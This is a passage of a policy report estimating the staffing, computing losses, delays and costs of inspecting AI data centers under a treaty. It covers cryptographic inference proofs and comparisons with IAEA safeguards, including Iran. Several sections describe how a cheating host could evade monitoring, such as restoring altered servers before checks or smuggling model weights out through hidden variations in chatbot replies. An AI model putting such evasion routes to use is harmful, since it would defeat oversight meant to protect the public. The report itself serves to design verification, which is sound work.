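The number of sites is even less certain than the work needed at each one. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centers worldwide, but that includes every kind, and probably only a small fraction contain AI chips. The number of chips is a better starting point. The earlier estimate of about 200 data centers the size of the example site would become about 2,000 if each held only 10,000 chips. These figures are bounds for a calculation, not counts of real buildings, because sites vary widely in size.

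A visit to a site with 10,000 chips would be shorter. Four inspectors might need two days there, which is eight inspector-days, plus eight for travel and eight for office analysis. The table converts these figures into full-time staff, assuming each person works 220 days a year. The staff numbers for visits include travel and office analysis, but those for resident inspectors include only the people at the sites.

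| Sites to inspect | One visit a year | Two visits a year | Two residents per site | Two people at all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with 100,000 chips | 18 | 36 | 100 | 500 |
| 200 with 100,000 chips | 72 | 143 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 with 10,000 chips | 218 | 436 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

The last two rows cover the same number of chips. Spreading them over ten times as many buildings triples the staff needed for visits, mainly because of extra travel and briefings, and requires ten times as many resident inspectors.

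Leaving out the smaller sites would greatly reduce the number of inspectors needed but could be risky. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips might work together on one large training run, and that a government trying to cheat would have a reason to spread the work out. If a host altered 125 servers across ten small sites, inspectors would still need only about 298 random checks in total to have a 95% chance of finding an altered server. But they would have to reach all ten sites before the host could restore the servers, which might require ten teams traveling at once.

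The draft treaty is meant to limit the number of sites. Clusters with less computing power than 1,000 H100 chips would move into larger monitored facilities, though their owners could keep using them remotely. Countries also could not spread chips across more sites than inspectors could handle. One suggested rule is that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Monitoring would begin with clusters above 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day and extend to those above 1,000 by the tenth day, so an inspectorate would need most of its staff almost immediately.

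The staff figures for visits are probably too low. They cover only time spent inspecting, traveling and analyzing results, not training, management or waiting. In the second row, which covers one yearly visit to 200 large sites, 72 people would supply about 6,700 inspector-days, or 93 each. The OPCW planned only about 27 inspector-days per professional post in 2024. At that rate, the visits would need about 250 people, more than twice the size of the OPCW's inspections program.

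Finding enough inspectors could be difficult, because AI companies pay engineers far more than international organizations pay inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, while 2,000 sites would need 4,000 resident inspectors. But most of the work in the task table calls for data center technicians, who are much easier to find than people who can design a frontier model. An inspectorate would need fewer AI specialists, who would review training records and judge unusual results, and many of them could work from headquarters.

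## How much computing time and business would an operator lose?

Inspectors could spend a week walking around the example site and cost its operator almost no computing. They could also stop the whole site for one hour and cost it $250,000. The loss depends on which accelerators have to stop working, and for how long. For a single check, the lost accelerator-hours are

*A* × *h* + *J* × (*c* + *r*).

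*A* is the number of accelerators that cannot do the host's work during the check, and *h* is the number of hours the check lasts. The other terms apply only if the check interrupts a larger job. *J* is the number of accelerators working on that job, *c* is the time since its last checkpoint (a saved copy of its progress from which it can resume), and *r* is the time it takes to restart. An operator who knows about the interruption in advance can save a checkpoint just before it, which brings *c* close to zero.

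### One server or the whole site

Each server in a training run holds part of the model or processes part of the data, and the servers combine their results at the end of every step. So if one of 12,500 servers drops out, the rest have to wait while the operator replaces it with a spare. The operator then loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since it was saved.

Inspections disrupt inference less than training, because one server or a small group usually holds a complete copy of the model. If inspectors take one group out of service, the operator can send that group's requests to the others.

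The table applies the formula to the example site, assuming that a surprise interruption comes 15 minutes after the last checkpoint and that restarting takes another 15 minutes.

| What happens | Accelerator-hours lost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors take 298 servers out for an hour each, and spares keep the job running | 2,384 | $6,000 |
| An inspector pulls one server out of a site-wide training run without warning | 50,000 | $125,000 |
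| The run pauses while three pairs of inspectors open 298 servers | 850,000 | $2.1 million |
| The whole site stops for 24 hours | 2.4 million | $6 million |

Opening the same random sample of 298 servers can therefore cost $6,000 or $2.1 million. The $6,000 approach requires enough spares to replace 2.4% of the site's servers at once, but an operator with only 50 spares could open the sample in six batches.

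Swapping servers takes time, and a dishonest host could use that time to undo an alteration. Inspectors would have to watch or seal each server from the moment they chose it, much as New START froze movement at a missile base once inspectors had selected it.

### Compared with ordinary breakdowns

Large training runs often stop even without inspections. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, during which the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to update software, and the other 419 were unplanned. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unplanned interruptions. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because most restarts were automatic.

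That is nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day. If breakdowns rise in proportion to the number of chips, a single training run across the example site would be interrupted about 47 times a day, or once every half hour. An operator that lost half an hour each time would make almost no progress. To keep its losses below 10%, it would have to recover from each interruption in about three minutes.

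The half-hour in the table is therefore probably too high for a run of this size. With a three-minute recovery, pulling out one server without warning would waste 5,000 accelerator-hours, worth $12,500. Pulling out all 298 servers one at a time this way would still cost $3.7 million, so it would make sense to remove them in batches.

Operators have become better at keeping training running since Llama 3. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reported in 2025 that a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on productive training. At the example site, losing 3% of the year to breakdowns would cost about $66 million, and losing 10% would cost $219 million. A single four-hour pause for inspectors would cost $1 million. Meta's and ByteDance's records come from clusters much smaller than the example site, but they suggest that a few well-managed inspections a year would add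 little to the time operators already lose to ordinary interruptions.

### Which checks fit into maintenance?

Meta's 47 planned interruptions came almost once a day. Inspectors who spent five and a half days at a similar site could expect about five such interruptions, and could do some of their work while the machines were already idle.

| Check | Effect on running work | When to do it |
|---|---|---|
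| Reading labels and tracing cables | None, if inspectors touch nothing | Any time |
| Opening sampled servers | Removes those servers, and may restart the job | In batches, when the job next restarts |
| Checking the software built into chips | May require restarting the server | During software updates |
| Fitting a tap to an outside cable | Cuts that cable briefly | One cable at a time, while others carry the traffic |
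| Fitting taps inside the training network | Stops training on the servers connected to it | Before the site opens, or during a full stop |

Doing checks during maintenance saves the most money when a site-wide run has to stop for another reason. If a breakdown has already forced a restart, the operator can swap out 50 sampled servers then with almost no extra delay.

However, the host usually decides when maintenance happens, so it could restore altered servers beforehand, as it could before a scheduled visit. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing which servers to check only after maintenance begins, but they would also need the right to stop some machines at other times.

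### Monitoring that never stops

Other methods take a little of the operator's computing time all year instead of a lot during a visit. At the example site, each percent of computing time is worth about $22 million a year.

| Method | Share of computing used | Yearly value at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap at the edge of the site | Close to zero in principle | Close to zero |
| Saving intermediate results | 1.2% to 13.1% | $25 million to $288 million |
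| Trusted hardware mode | 2.9% to 15.4% | $64 million to $337 million |
| Recomputing 1% of the work | 1% | $22 million |
| Making all the software repeatable | About 5% to 50% | $110 million to $1.1 billion |
| Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips | Close to zero for text inference | Close to zero, but no large-scale training |

An edge tap should use almost no accelerator time, because the traffic that training servers exchange inside the cluster never passes through it. It does affect customers' traffic, because the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose rewrites parts of each data packet and changes its timing to stop the host from hiding messages in either. This would slightly delay every packet, and a single connection of the usual speed could carry millions of packets a second. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, because the device is still a design.

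A tap at the edge cannot record what happens inside the chips, but the host could save some of a model's intermediate results as it runs for inspectors to check afterwards. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested this with a model of 4 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 1.2% when the computer handled one short request and by 13.1% when it handled eight long ones together. The single short request was the only one of six combinations to meet Song's target of 3% or less. The higher figures may be more relevant to a large cluster, which serves many requests at once, but a small model on a single computer is weak evidence for a site of 100,000 accelerators.

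Trusted hardware mode uses on-chip attestation, described earlier, and also protects the chip's work from outsiders. Song cites tests on an H100 in which this mode reduced throughput by 15.4% with one request at a time but by only 2.9% with 64 at once, so the burden was smaller under heavy use. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be impossible if the manufacturer and the host belong to rival countries.

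Bigger savings are possible if the inspectorate is allowed to have the model. Song describes a method, TOPLOC, that stores 258 bytes of fingerprints for every 32 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A checker can compare these with a single fresh pass through the model. This works if the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, but a secret model would have to be checked inside a facility that both sides trusted.

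### How much work must inspectors rerun?

Rerunning 1% of the example site's work takes 8.76 million accelerator-hours a year, which would keep 1,000 accelerators busy full-time. Whether inspectors need to rerun that much depends on the size of the smallest piece of work they can rerun by itself. In the earlier example of a training run at the EU's threshold, inspectors needed about 380 random checks.

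If each piece is half an hour of work by the whole site, rerunning 380 pieces would take 19 million accelerator-hours, or 2.2% of the year's computing, worth about $48 million. If inspectors could rerun a single ten-second training step instead, the 380 reruns would take only about 106,000 accelerator-hours, worth $264,000. The host would have to save enough information to restart from any step the inspectors chose, and saving it could slow the training.

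The rerun also has to give the same answer as the original run. AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Inspectors might then be unable to tell a harmless difference from a false record. The host can avoid this with software that always does the arithmetic in the same order, but that software may be slower. It also has to run for all the declared work, because nobody knows beforehand which pieces the inspectors will pick.

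Estimates of that slowdown vary widely. Song cites a software library that makes results repeatable but slows inference on one GPU by 58% to 98%. If those figures are increases in running time, the site would lose 37% to 50% of its capacity. Two AI developers have reported much smaller slowdowns in their own production training. Thinking Machines gives about 5%, and DeepSeek calls its slowdown minimal. The library Song cites uses high-precision arithmetic and aims for identical results on different machines, which may explain some of the gap. Even a 5% slowdown would take up five times as much computing time as rerunning 1% of the work, so an estimate that counts only the reruns could miss most of the burden.

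### Limiting bandwidth instead

The bandwidth limit described earlier divides the site into groups of 128 chips with slow connections between them. If one group produces 50,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, its output is 0.2 megabytes a second, well under a limit of one megabyte a second. Training a model of 100 billion parameters across several groups might require each group to send 200 gigabytes after every step, which would take more than two days at that limit.

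The separation is smaller than it looks. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a chatbot service typically wraps each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, which raises the bandwidth needed for the same text to ten megabytes a second. The operator would have to add the formatting outside the restricted group, or the agreement would have to allow ten times as much bandwidth. Training methods that compress what the groups exchange could also work well over a slow connection.

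The limit would cause bigger problems for products other than text. If an image takes one megabyte, the limit would let a group of 128 accelerators deliver one image a second. If each accelerator could make one image a second, more than 99% of the group's capacity would be unused. Raising the limit to 128 megabytes a second would solve this, but the group could then send its 200 gigabytes of training data in 26 minutes. A company that sells image or video generation might therefore have to accept more intrusive monitoring or close that part of its business, while a rival that sells only text would be barely affected.

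### What did FlashProve prove?

Cryptographic proofs require more computing than any other method discussed here. The best recent figures for a large model come from FlashProve, a research prototype from Anthropic and academic partners. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development and show customers which model answered them.

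The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. After the model answers a request, the provider generates a proof that anyone with the commitment can check. The researchers tested this on Llama 4 Maverick, a public Meta model that has about 400 billion parameters and uses roughly 17 billion for each token. The main test used requests of 1,024 tokens and checked one generated token per request. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to the speed.

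One H100 with 24 processor cores could prove about 110 tokens a second. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the proofs took about 72 times as much computing per GPU as ordinary inference across the tests, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load. The ordinary inference software ran the same model on eight H100s. Committing to the weights took another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

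The 70-fold figure is relative to the time a model takes to read a prompt. Reading usually takes less computing per token than writing, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but writes a reply one token at a time. For a service that writes long replies, the proofs would probably take less than 70 times the computing time of the original work.

A valid FlashProve proof shows that the committed model would have chosen the checked tokens. However, the tested model was a version that used only whole-number arithmetic and 4-bit weights, while commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. None of 192 replies generated by ordinary software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest company could therefore fail the strict check unless it served the whole-number version to its customers. FlashProve also has a looser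 check that allows some differences, but passing it doesn't establish how the text was generated.

The test also covered only inference, so even a correct proof for every reply would not help inspectors detect a forbidden training run on other servers in the same building. The mathematical guarantees apply to a slow reference program for checking proofs and do not automatically extend to the fast one that people would use every day. Anthropic describes the published code as an unmaintained research project and has announced no plans to use it in its own services.

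### Proving everything or a sample

If the example site had to prove every response, and each proof took 72 times as much computing as the response itself, it would need 7.2 million more accelerators. Without them, it could use only 1.4% of its accelerators to serve customers and would need the rest for proofs. To keep the overhead at 1%, it could prove only one response in 7,200.

A random sample, such as the 3,200 checks in the earlier example, could still be very cheap. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different way to check inference, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. At that speed, 3,200 such proofs would take 52 accelerator-hours and cost about $130. The figure of 110 tokens a second implies less time per request, presumably because the prover handles many requests together.

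For random audits of inference, the 70- to 95-fold overhead therefore matters much less than the problem of whole-number arithmetic. The audit would still need a tap or other record that fixed all the replies before inspectors drew their sample. Otherwise the host could prepare proofs only for honest replies and leave out the rest.

Song's system is meant to solve the arithmetic problem by proving work that ordinary floating-point software has already done. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, one proof took about 103 times as long as the inference. Song suggests proving at most 1% of responses, so that proofs take no more computing than serving customers does. For a treaty, the larger problem is that the default setting would let a provider skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Reducing that allowance to 10% would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computing.

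Proof systems also differ in how well they protect secrets. *Sable* (2026), a paper on a competing system, warns that proofs without full secrecy would reveal a model's private weights after about 20,000 uses. At 3,200 audits a year, that would take just over six years. FlashProve is meant to keep the weights hidden however many proofs the provider issues.

Proving training is even harder. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report on a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small add-on to a finished model. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof of one step uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the prover has to work through the model layer by layer. Proving a full training run at the frontier would take much more computation.

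This overhead may fall quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers had greatly narrowed the gap over the previous two years and that real-time proofs were becoming plausible for frontier models. For now, inspectors would have a better chance of checking training by rerunning parts of it.

### Business losses that accelerator-hours miss

Escorting inspectors is probably the smallest commercial burden. If each of three inspector pairs needs one escort and one technician for five and a half days, the operator loses 33 staff-days, which would cost about $26,000 at an assumed $800 a day. But the technicians may be hard to spare at a site that has dozens of breakdowns a day.

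Delaying new equipment could cost an operator more than pausing the whole site for four hours, even though no running computer stops. If 10,000 new accelerators had to wait three days for an inspector's approval, the operator would lose 720,000 accelerator-hours, worth $1.8 million.

Verification may also discourage software updates. An update that changes the order of the arithmetic can make old work impossible to reproduce, so the operator would have to keep the previous software and test the new version before using it. If these tests delayed a 2% speed improvement by a month, the site would lose about $3.7 million of computing. Operators update their software often, and requiring approval for each change might bother them more than the inspections.

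Contracts can make a short interruption expensive. If the operator has promised its customers 99.9% availability each month, which allows about 44 minutes of downtime, a four-hour pause would break that promise. If the contract required a refund of 10% of the monthly fee, and customers paid for the whole site at the assumed price, the operator would owe them $18 million for a pause that lost $1 million worth of computing. Governments could exempt treaty inspections from such guarantees, but customers would then bear the loss.

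Cloud tenants, the companies that rent computers in someone else's data center, are a harder problem. An operator that rents out whole servers may not know what its tenants run on them, so it cannot declare that work accurately or rerun it later. The tenants would have to keep the records. Under Cankaya and colleagues' design, the host would also store the keys to encrypted traffic so that a secure facility could decrypt a sample later. A bank or hospital that chose the service because the operator could not read its data might not agree to this.

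The same design could interfere with remote maintenance. Temperatures, fan speeds and power readings are hard for inspectors to check, and a host could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues therefore expect the rules to limit how much of this information leaves the site. But operators and manufacturers use these readings to find failing equipment, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool sends operating data to an outside service. An operator might have to choose between the inspection design and Nvidia's tool, or get special permission to use both.

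### Who would lose the most?

The same rule can burden one company much more than its competitor. A developer with public weights could let inspectors run the model on their own machines, while one with secret weights would need proofs or a secure facility. Companies with older chips could also be at a disadvantage. Baker and colleagues warn that verification using chips' built-in security features may require replacing chips that are not secure enough.

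Small companies could face a large burden relative to their size. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, or about $500,000 of chips at 2025 prices. A startup with three ordinary AI servers would exceed that limit and would probably have to move them to a monitored facility, whereas a large company might already own one.

Even a modest slowdown could affect a race between competitors. If a company's training run takes 90 days without monitoring, a 5% loss of capacity adds almost five days, and a 13% loss adds about two weeks. Two four-hour pauses would add only eight hours. Monitoring would be most unfair if a rival in a country outside the agreement had none. Among members, applying the same methods to similar work and publishing how many hours each site lost would help make it fairer.

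Uneven burdens could also weaken the agreement. Both honest and dishonest operators would have a reason to move work to sites below the size limit, or to countries with fewer checks. The inspectorate would then see a smaller share of the world's computing, even if every inspection went well.

### Would the chips otherwise have to be switched off?

These losses look smaller if the alternative is a shutdown, the fallback mentioned earlier. Switching off an entire data center is relatively easy to verify, because its power use falls from 100 megawatts to almost nothing.

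Suppose an agreement bans large training runs but allows inference, and inference makes up 60% of the example site's work. The ban would cost the operator 40% of its computing, or $876 million a year. If monitoring then took 13% of the rest, it would cost another $171 million a year. The operator would keep computing worth $1.14 billion a year, all of which it would lose in a shutdown. A monitoring method that took half of the permitted capacity would still leave the operator better off than a shutdown.

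It is less clear that a shutdown is the alternative. Scher and Thiergart consider many agreements feasible soon, with physical access used in place of unfinished technology. Baker and colleagues expect that hosts can get around the technical methods until there is substantial progress. They think interviews and whistleblower programs could provide some assurance with little preparation, although it is hard to predict how well these would work.

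Instead of shutting down a whole site, governments could switch off part of it, or allow inference only on groups of chips with slow connections. Scher and colleagues' own draft would preserve access to existing AI models, and they expect better controls on the chips to permit more use with fewer inspections. The claim that chips would have to be switched off is therefore most convincing for sites that want to keep training large models, and much weaker for sites that could prove they can only run finished ones.

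An operator would also have to consider how likely a shutdown was. Let *p* be the chance that governments would shut the site down if they had no workable verification, and let *v* be the share of computing that verification would take. If the site would otherwise run freely, the operator can expect to keep 1 − *p* of its computing without verification and 1 − *v* with it, so verification leaves it with more computing only if *p* is greater than *v*. A method that takes 13% of the site's capacity is worth accepting to avoid a 50% chance of a shutdown, but not a 5% chance.

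That comparison assumes that verification only replaces a shutdown. Verification could also make restrictions more likely, because governments may refuse to limit their own companies unless they can check on their rivals. Without workable verification, there might be no agreement, and the operator would keep all of its computing. An operator that expected this would have a financial reason to hope that verification stayed impractical.

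## How long would an answer take?

Time to result, as defined earlier, starts with the decision to check something. A rival government will also care about the time before that decision, when a violation may be under way unnoticed. The whole delay has seven stages. First, somebody notices a reason to check, such as a tip, an alarm or a strange satellite image. The inspectorate then notifies the host, gains access, collects evidence, analyzes it, hears the host's explanation and reaches a finding.

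The table estimates the last six stages for the example site.

| Stage | Ordinary case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Giving notice | 1 day | 5 days |
| Gaining access | 1 day | 30 days |
| Collecting evidence | 6 days | 12 days |
| Analyzing it | 7 days | 60 days |
| Hearing the host's explanation | 7 days | 90 days |
| Reaching a finding | 3 days | 30 days |
| Total | 25 days | 227 days |

In the ordinary case, the times for collecting and analyzing evidence come from the full visit estimated earlier, with six inspectors on site and six analysts at headquarters. The other figures are assumptions.

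If nine checks in ten were ordinary and one was slow, the average would be 45 days. That average would mostly reflect honest hosts. A host with something to hide has a reason to delay every stage, for instance by disputing the inspectors' visas, handing over records in an awkward format or changing its explanation. Violations are therefore likely to be more common among the slow cases than among the quick ones. If a host never lets inspectors in, the case never produces a result and is left out of the average. To report its speed honestly, an inspectorate would have to publish its longest cases and the number still open.

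### The IAEA's deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have worked with explicit deadlines since the 1970s. The IAEA starts from the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. It assumes, as a worst case, that the state has already built the necessary workshops, tested the process and assembled the rest of the bomb.

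The IAEA set its timeliness goals roughly in line with these estimates.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 3–12 months | One year |

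The goals determine how often inspectors check a stock. They apply to states for which the IAEA has not reached the broader conclusion described earlier, but the agency may allow more time for other states. The goals are meant to let inspectors discover missing material before it can become a weapon, while other governments can still respond.

The goal for metal does not quite fit that reasoning, because a month is three or four times the conversion time. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calls this puzzling. He considers seven to ten days realistic, since he estimates that the Los Alamos laboratory made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also argues that a month is too short for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff could hardly write their report in that time, let alone get it through the agency's board and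 the UN Security Council. A deadline based only on conversion time leaves out the time governments need to respond.

### Seventeen months in Iran

Before June 2025, the IAEA carried out inspections in Iran almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities on June 13, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff for their safety. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

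The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes what followed. On July 30, the agency reminded Iran of the one-month goal and said that checking its highly enriched uranium was overdue. By mid-November, inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power plant and some other undamaged facilities, but they had not entered any of the seven damaged ones that had held nuclear material. The agency's last estimate of Iran's stock included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities.

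In February 2026, the agency saw vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that the agency asked for access on February 6 and that Iran answered the same day, repeating that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections impossible. The agency had noticed the activity and received an answer fairly quickly, but its inspectors still could not go in, and three weeks later the United States and Israel attacked again.

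Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites by November 19. A check that was supposed to happen within a month had not happened in more than seventeen months. Faster laboratories or better cameras at headquarters would not have shortened that delay.

Iran's refusal to admit inspectors does not prove that it diverted the uranium. The attacks interrupted the inspections, and Iran accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the attacks. An AI agreement would face the same ambiguity if a host closed its data centers to inspectors during a military crisis.

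One partial remedy, suggested by Baker and colleagues, is for an agreement to define a failure to cooperate as a procedural violation and let the other parties presume it was hiding a substantive one. If access were due within 24 hours, they would have grounds to act by the second day. But their response could still be slow. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council only in September 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, about fifteen months after the inspections broke off.

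Refusing inspectors access could do more damage at a data center than at a nuclear site. If inspectors return to Isfahan, they can weigh any uranium still there, however late they arrive. A data center operator that kept inspectors out for a month could finish a training run, copy the model and erase the disks.

### A training run in 29 days

The closest AI equivalent of conversion time is the length of the forbidden training run. Suppose each accelerator can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, which gives the 4 × 10¹⁴ assumed in earlier sections. The time the example site needs for a run of 10²⁶ operations is then

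10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The answer changes in proportion to the threshold and the size of the cluster.

| Size of run | 10,000 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators | 1,000,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
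| 10²⁷ operations | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |

Like the IAEA's conversion times, these figures assume that the host has prepared everything in advance, in this case the code, the data and enough working chips. Breakdowns would add a few days to a 29-day run. Chips twice as fast would cut it to about two weeks, so if an agreement set its deadlines in days, the parties would need to revise them as hardware improved.

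A run that started the day after a yearly visit would finish eleven months before the inspectors came back. Even if the visit came on a random date, it would have only an 8% chance of falling during the run.

More frequent visits are of limited help. Inspectors can be sure of a finding before the run ends only if the time between visits plus the time to result is shorter than the run. In the ordinary case above, a result takes 25 days, which leaves four days between visits. Each visit lasts almost six days, so inspectors would always be on site. If they could reach a finding in 15 days, a visit every two weeks would be enough, but those 26 visits would take about 870 inspector-days a year, roughly twice what two resident inspectors would supply. No schedule of visits could catch the 2.9-day run in time.

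### Keeping the evidence, and keeping the model in

Records can solve half of this problem. In the network tap design by Cankaya and colleagues, the inspectorate and the host can both timestamp each hash almost as soon as the device computes it. An operator that later deletes the data behind a hash cannot produce that data on request, and the agreement could treat this failure as a violation. Power meters could also help by showing that the chips were busy during weeks when the host declared little work.

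The other half is stopping the run. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that an agreement which detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning". He wants checks during training and a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run, with consequences agreed in advance.

A tap might also give inspectors more time after training ends. A one-terabyte model could leave an unmonitored site in 80 seconds over a single 100-gigabit connection, a normal speed at the edge of a data center. With a tap in place, the host would have to hide the model in permitted traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs could send it out in under three days by hiding it in tiny variations in its chatbot's replies. The example site has half as many chips and would need nearly five days. These are worst-case figures, because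 they assume that every chip is serving customers and that the host controls all the replies. Still, a few extra days could matter to an inspectorate that is already suspicious. The delay would matter less if the host could use the finished model inside the building.

### Which method gives the fastest answer?

One run of 10²⁶ operations would make up about 8% of the example site's computing in a year, so inspectors searching that year's records would need 37 random checks for a 95% chance of hitting part of the run. The table compares this search with the other methods, assuming the inspectorate has 1,000 trusted accelerators unless stated otherwise.

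| Method | Machine time | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | None | About a day and a half for six inspectors, plus about a day for mismatches |
| Reviewing logs | Minutes to hours | Two days for two inspectors, or longer if something looks odd |
| Rerunning 37 ten-second training steps | 10 hours | Days, if the results differ slightly |
| Rerunning 37 half-hour pieces | 77 days | The same |
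| 3,200 proofs of inference | 52 hours on one H100, or half an hour on 100 | Little, if the proofs pass |
| Proofs of 37 ten-second training steps | More than a year | Unknown |

The times for counting and log review are estimates, mostly from the earlier task table. The time for inference proofs comes from the published FlashProve speed given earlier. The last row assumes that the factor of about 1,000 that Xia, Xu and Wang reported for light fine-tuning also holds for full training, which may well be too optimistic. The methods answer different questions, so a two-day chip count cannot replace a ten-hour rerun.

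The inspectorate could cut the 77 days to eight by buying ten times as many trusted accelerators, but it would be far cheaper to shorten the delay by having the host save its progress often enough for ten-second reruns.

Software can detect that two results differ, but people have to decide whether the difference comes from rounding, a broken chip or a lie, and whether it amounts to a violation. That judgment can take far longer than the computing. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully since 2019. Reaching that finding took about six years, even though inspectors were in the country for most of that time.

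### Checking while the run is under way

Suppose inspectors rerun one random piece of the site's work every day. If the whole site is working on a forbidden run under a false description, the first check should expose it, so inspectors do not have to wait for a year of records to build up.

A careful host might use only a tenth of the site. The run would then take 289 days, and each daily check would have a 10% chance of finding it. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding it within 29 days. If the host used only a hundredth of the site, the run would take almost eight years, and inspectors would need about ten months to have the same chance of finding it. In both cases they would probably find the run before it was much more than a tenth complete. The host therefore gains little by going slowly, as long as the checks are truly random and a false record fails when inspectors test it.

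Rerunning one ten-second step of the whole site would take 1,000 trusted accelerators about 17 minutes. At the ordinary pace assumed above, people would then need 17 days to analyze the mismatch, hear from the host and reach a finding. The finding would come on about day 18 of a 29-day run that used the whole site, but two weeks after the 2.9-day run had ended. An agreement with a low threshold would therefore need a rule that work stops automatically during the investigation.

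Such a rule makes false alarms expensive. Daily checks at 200 sites add up to 73,000 a year, and if one in a thousand wrongly showed a mismatch, honest operators would have to stop 73 times a year. At the example site, a 17-day pause would cost $102 million. The detection goals that advisers drew up for the IAEA in 1977 covered the false alarm rate as well as the amount of material, the detection time and the chance of detection. An AI agreement would also need numbers for all four.

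### What speed costs

Every way of getting an answer sooner adds to another burden. If an operator gets one day's notice, rather than the five days a chemical plant gets, it has to keep escorts and technicians available at all times. Permanent equipment shortens the first stages the most, but it costs money. Saving enough of the host's work for later checks may slow the computers all year.

Doubling the staff might cut only about a quarter of the 25 days. Twelve inspectors instead of six could collect the evidence in about three days instead of six, and twice as many analysts might save another three or four, but the operator would have to escort twice as many people at once. Cutting the host's time to explain from seven days to two would save almost as much time at no expense, though it would also raise the risk of accusing an honest operator by mistake.

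A slow finding can still deter if it is certain, so speed may be unnecessary. The IAEA's rules name deterrence as an aim of safeguards, although the passage Cochran quotes specifies deterrence "by the risk of early detection". If a government cares 10% less about a penalty for each year it is delayed, a 95% chance of the penalty in a year would deter it about as much as an 86% chance today, and much more than a 50% chance today. Reliable records may therefore matter more than speed when the penalty is a fine, lost market access or extra inspections.

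The objection fails if the forbidden model makes the penalty impossible to impose. Daley thinks a decisive and lasting lead in AI is possible, and a government that expected one might cheat even if it were certain to be caught a year later. If both sides expect any lead to be small and temporary, slow findings can probably deter most cheating. Governments that fear falling behind permanently will want the answer before the training run ends, and will have to accept the permanent equipment needed to get it.

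## What would a regime cost, per data center and in total?

For *N* similar data centers, the total regime cost per year is

*F* + *N* × (*K* ÷ *L* + *I* + *C* + *H*).

*F* is the inspectorate's central fixed cost, including headquarters, training, laboratories and research. The other letters describe one site. *K* is the price of its monitoring equipment, and *L* is the number of years the equipment lasts. *I* is the yearly cost of inspectors' work, including travel and office analysis. *C* is the value of lost computing and of any computing used for reruns, and *H* is the cost of the host's staff. If the inspectorate compensates an operator for lost computing, that cost shifts to the inspectorate and the total stays the same.

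The part in brackets is the marginal cost, which is the cost of adding one more site. The average cost per site is higher because it includes a share of *F*. Suppose *F* is $40 million and each site adds $0.4 million. The average is then $4.4 million with ten sites and $0.6 million with 200. The OPCW's budgets show a similar gap: an extra inspection in 2027 costs about €31,000, while the average is €142,000. Marginal cost can also jump, such as when a secure facility is full and the next site requires another facility.

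### What others have estimated

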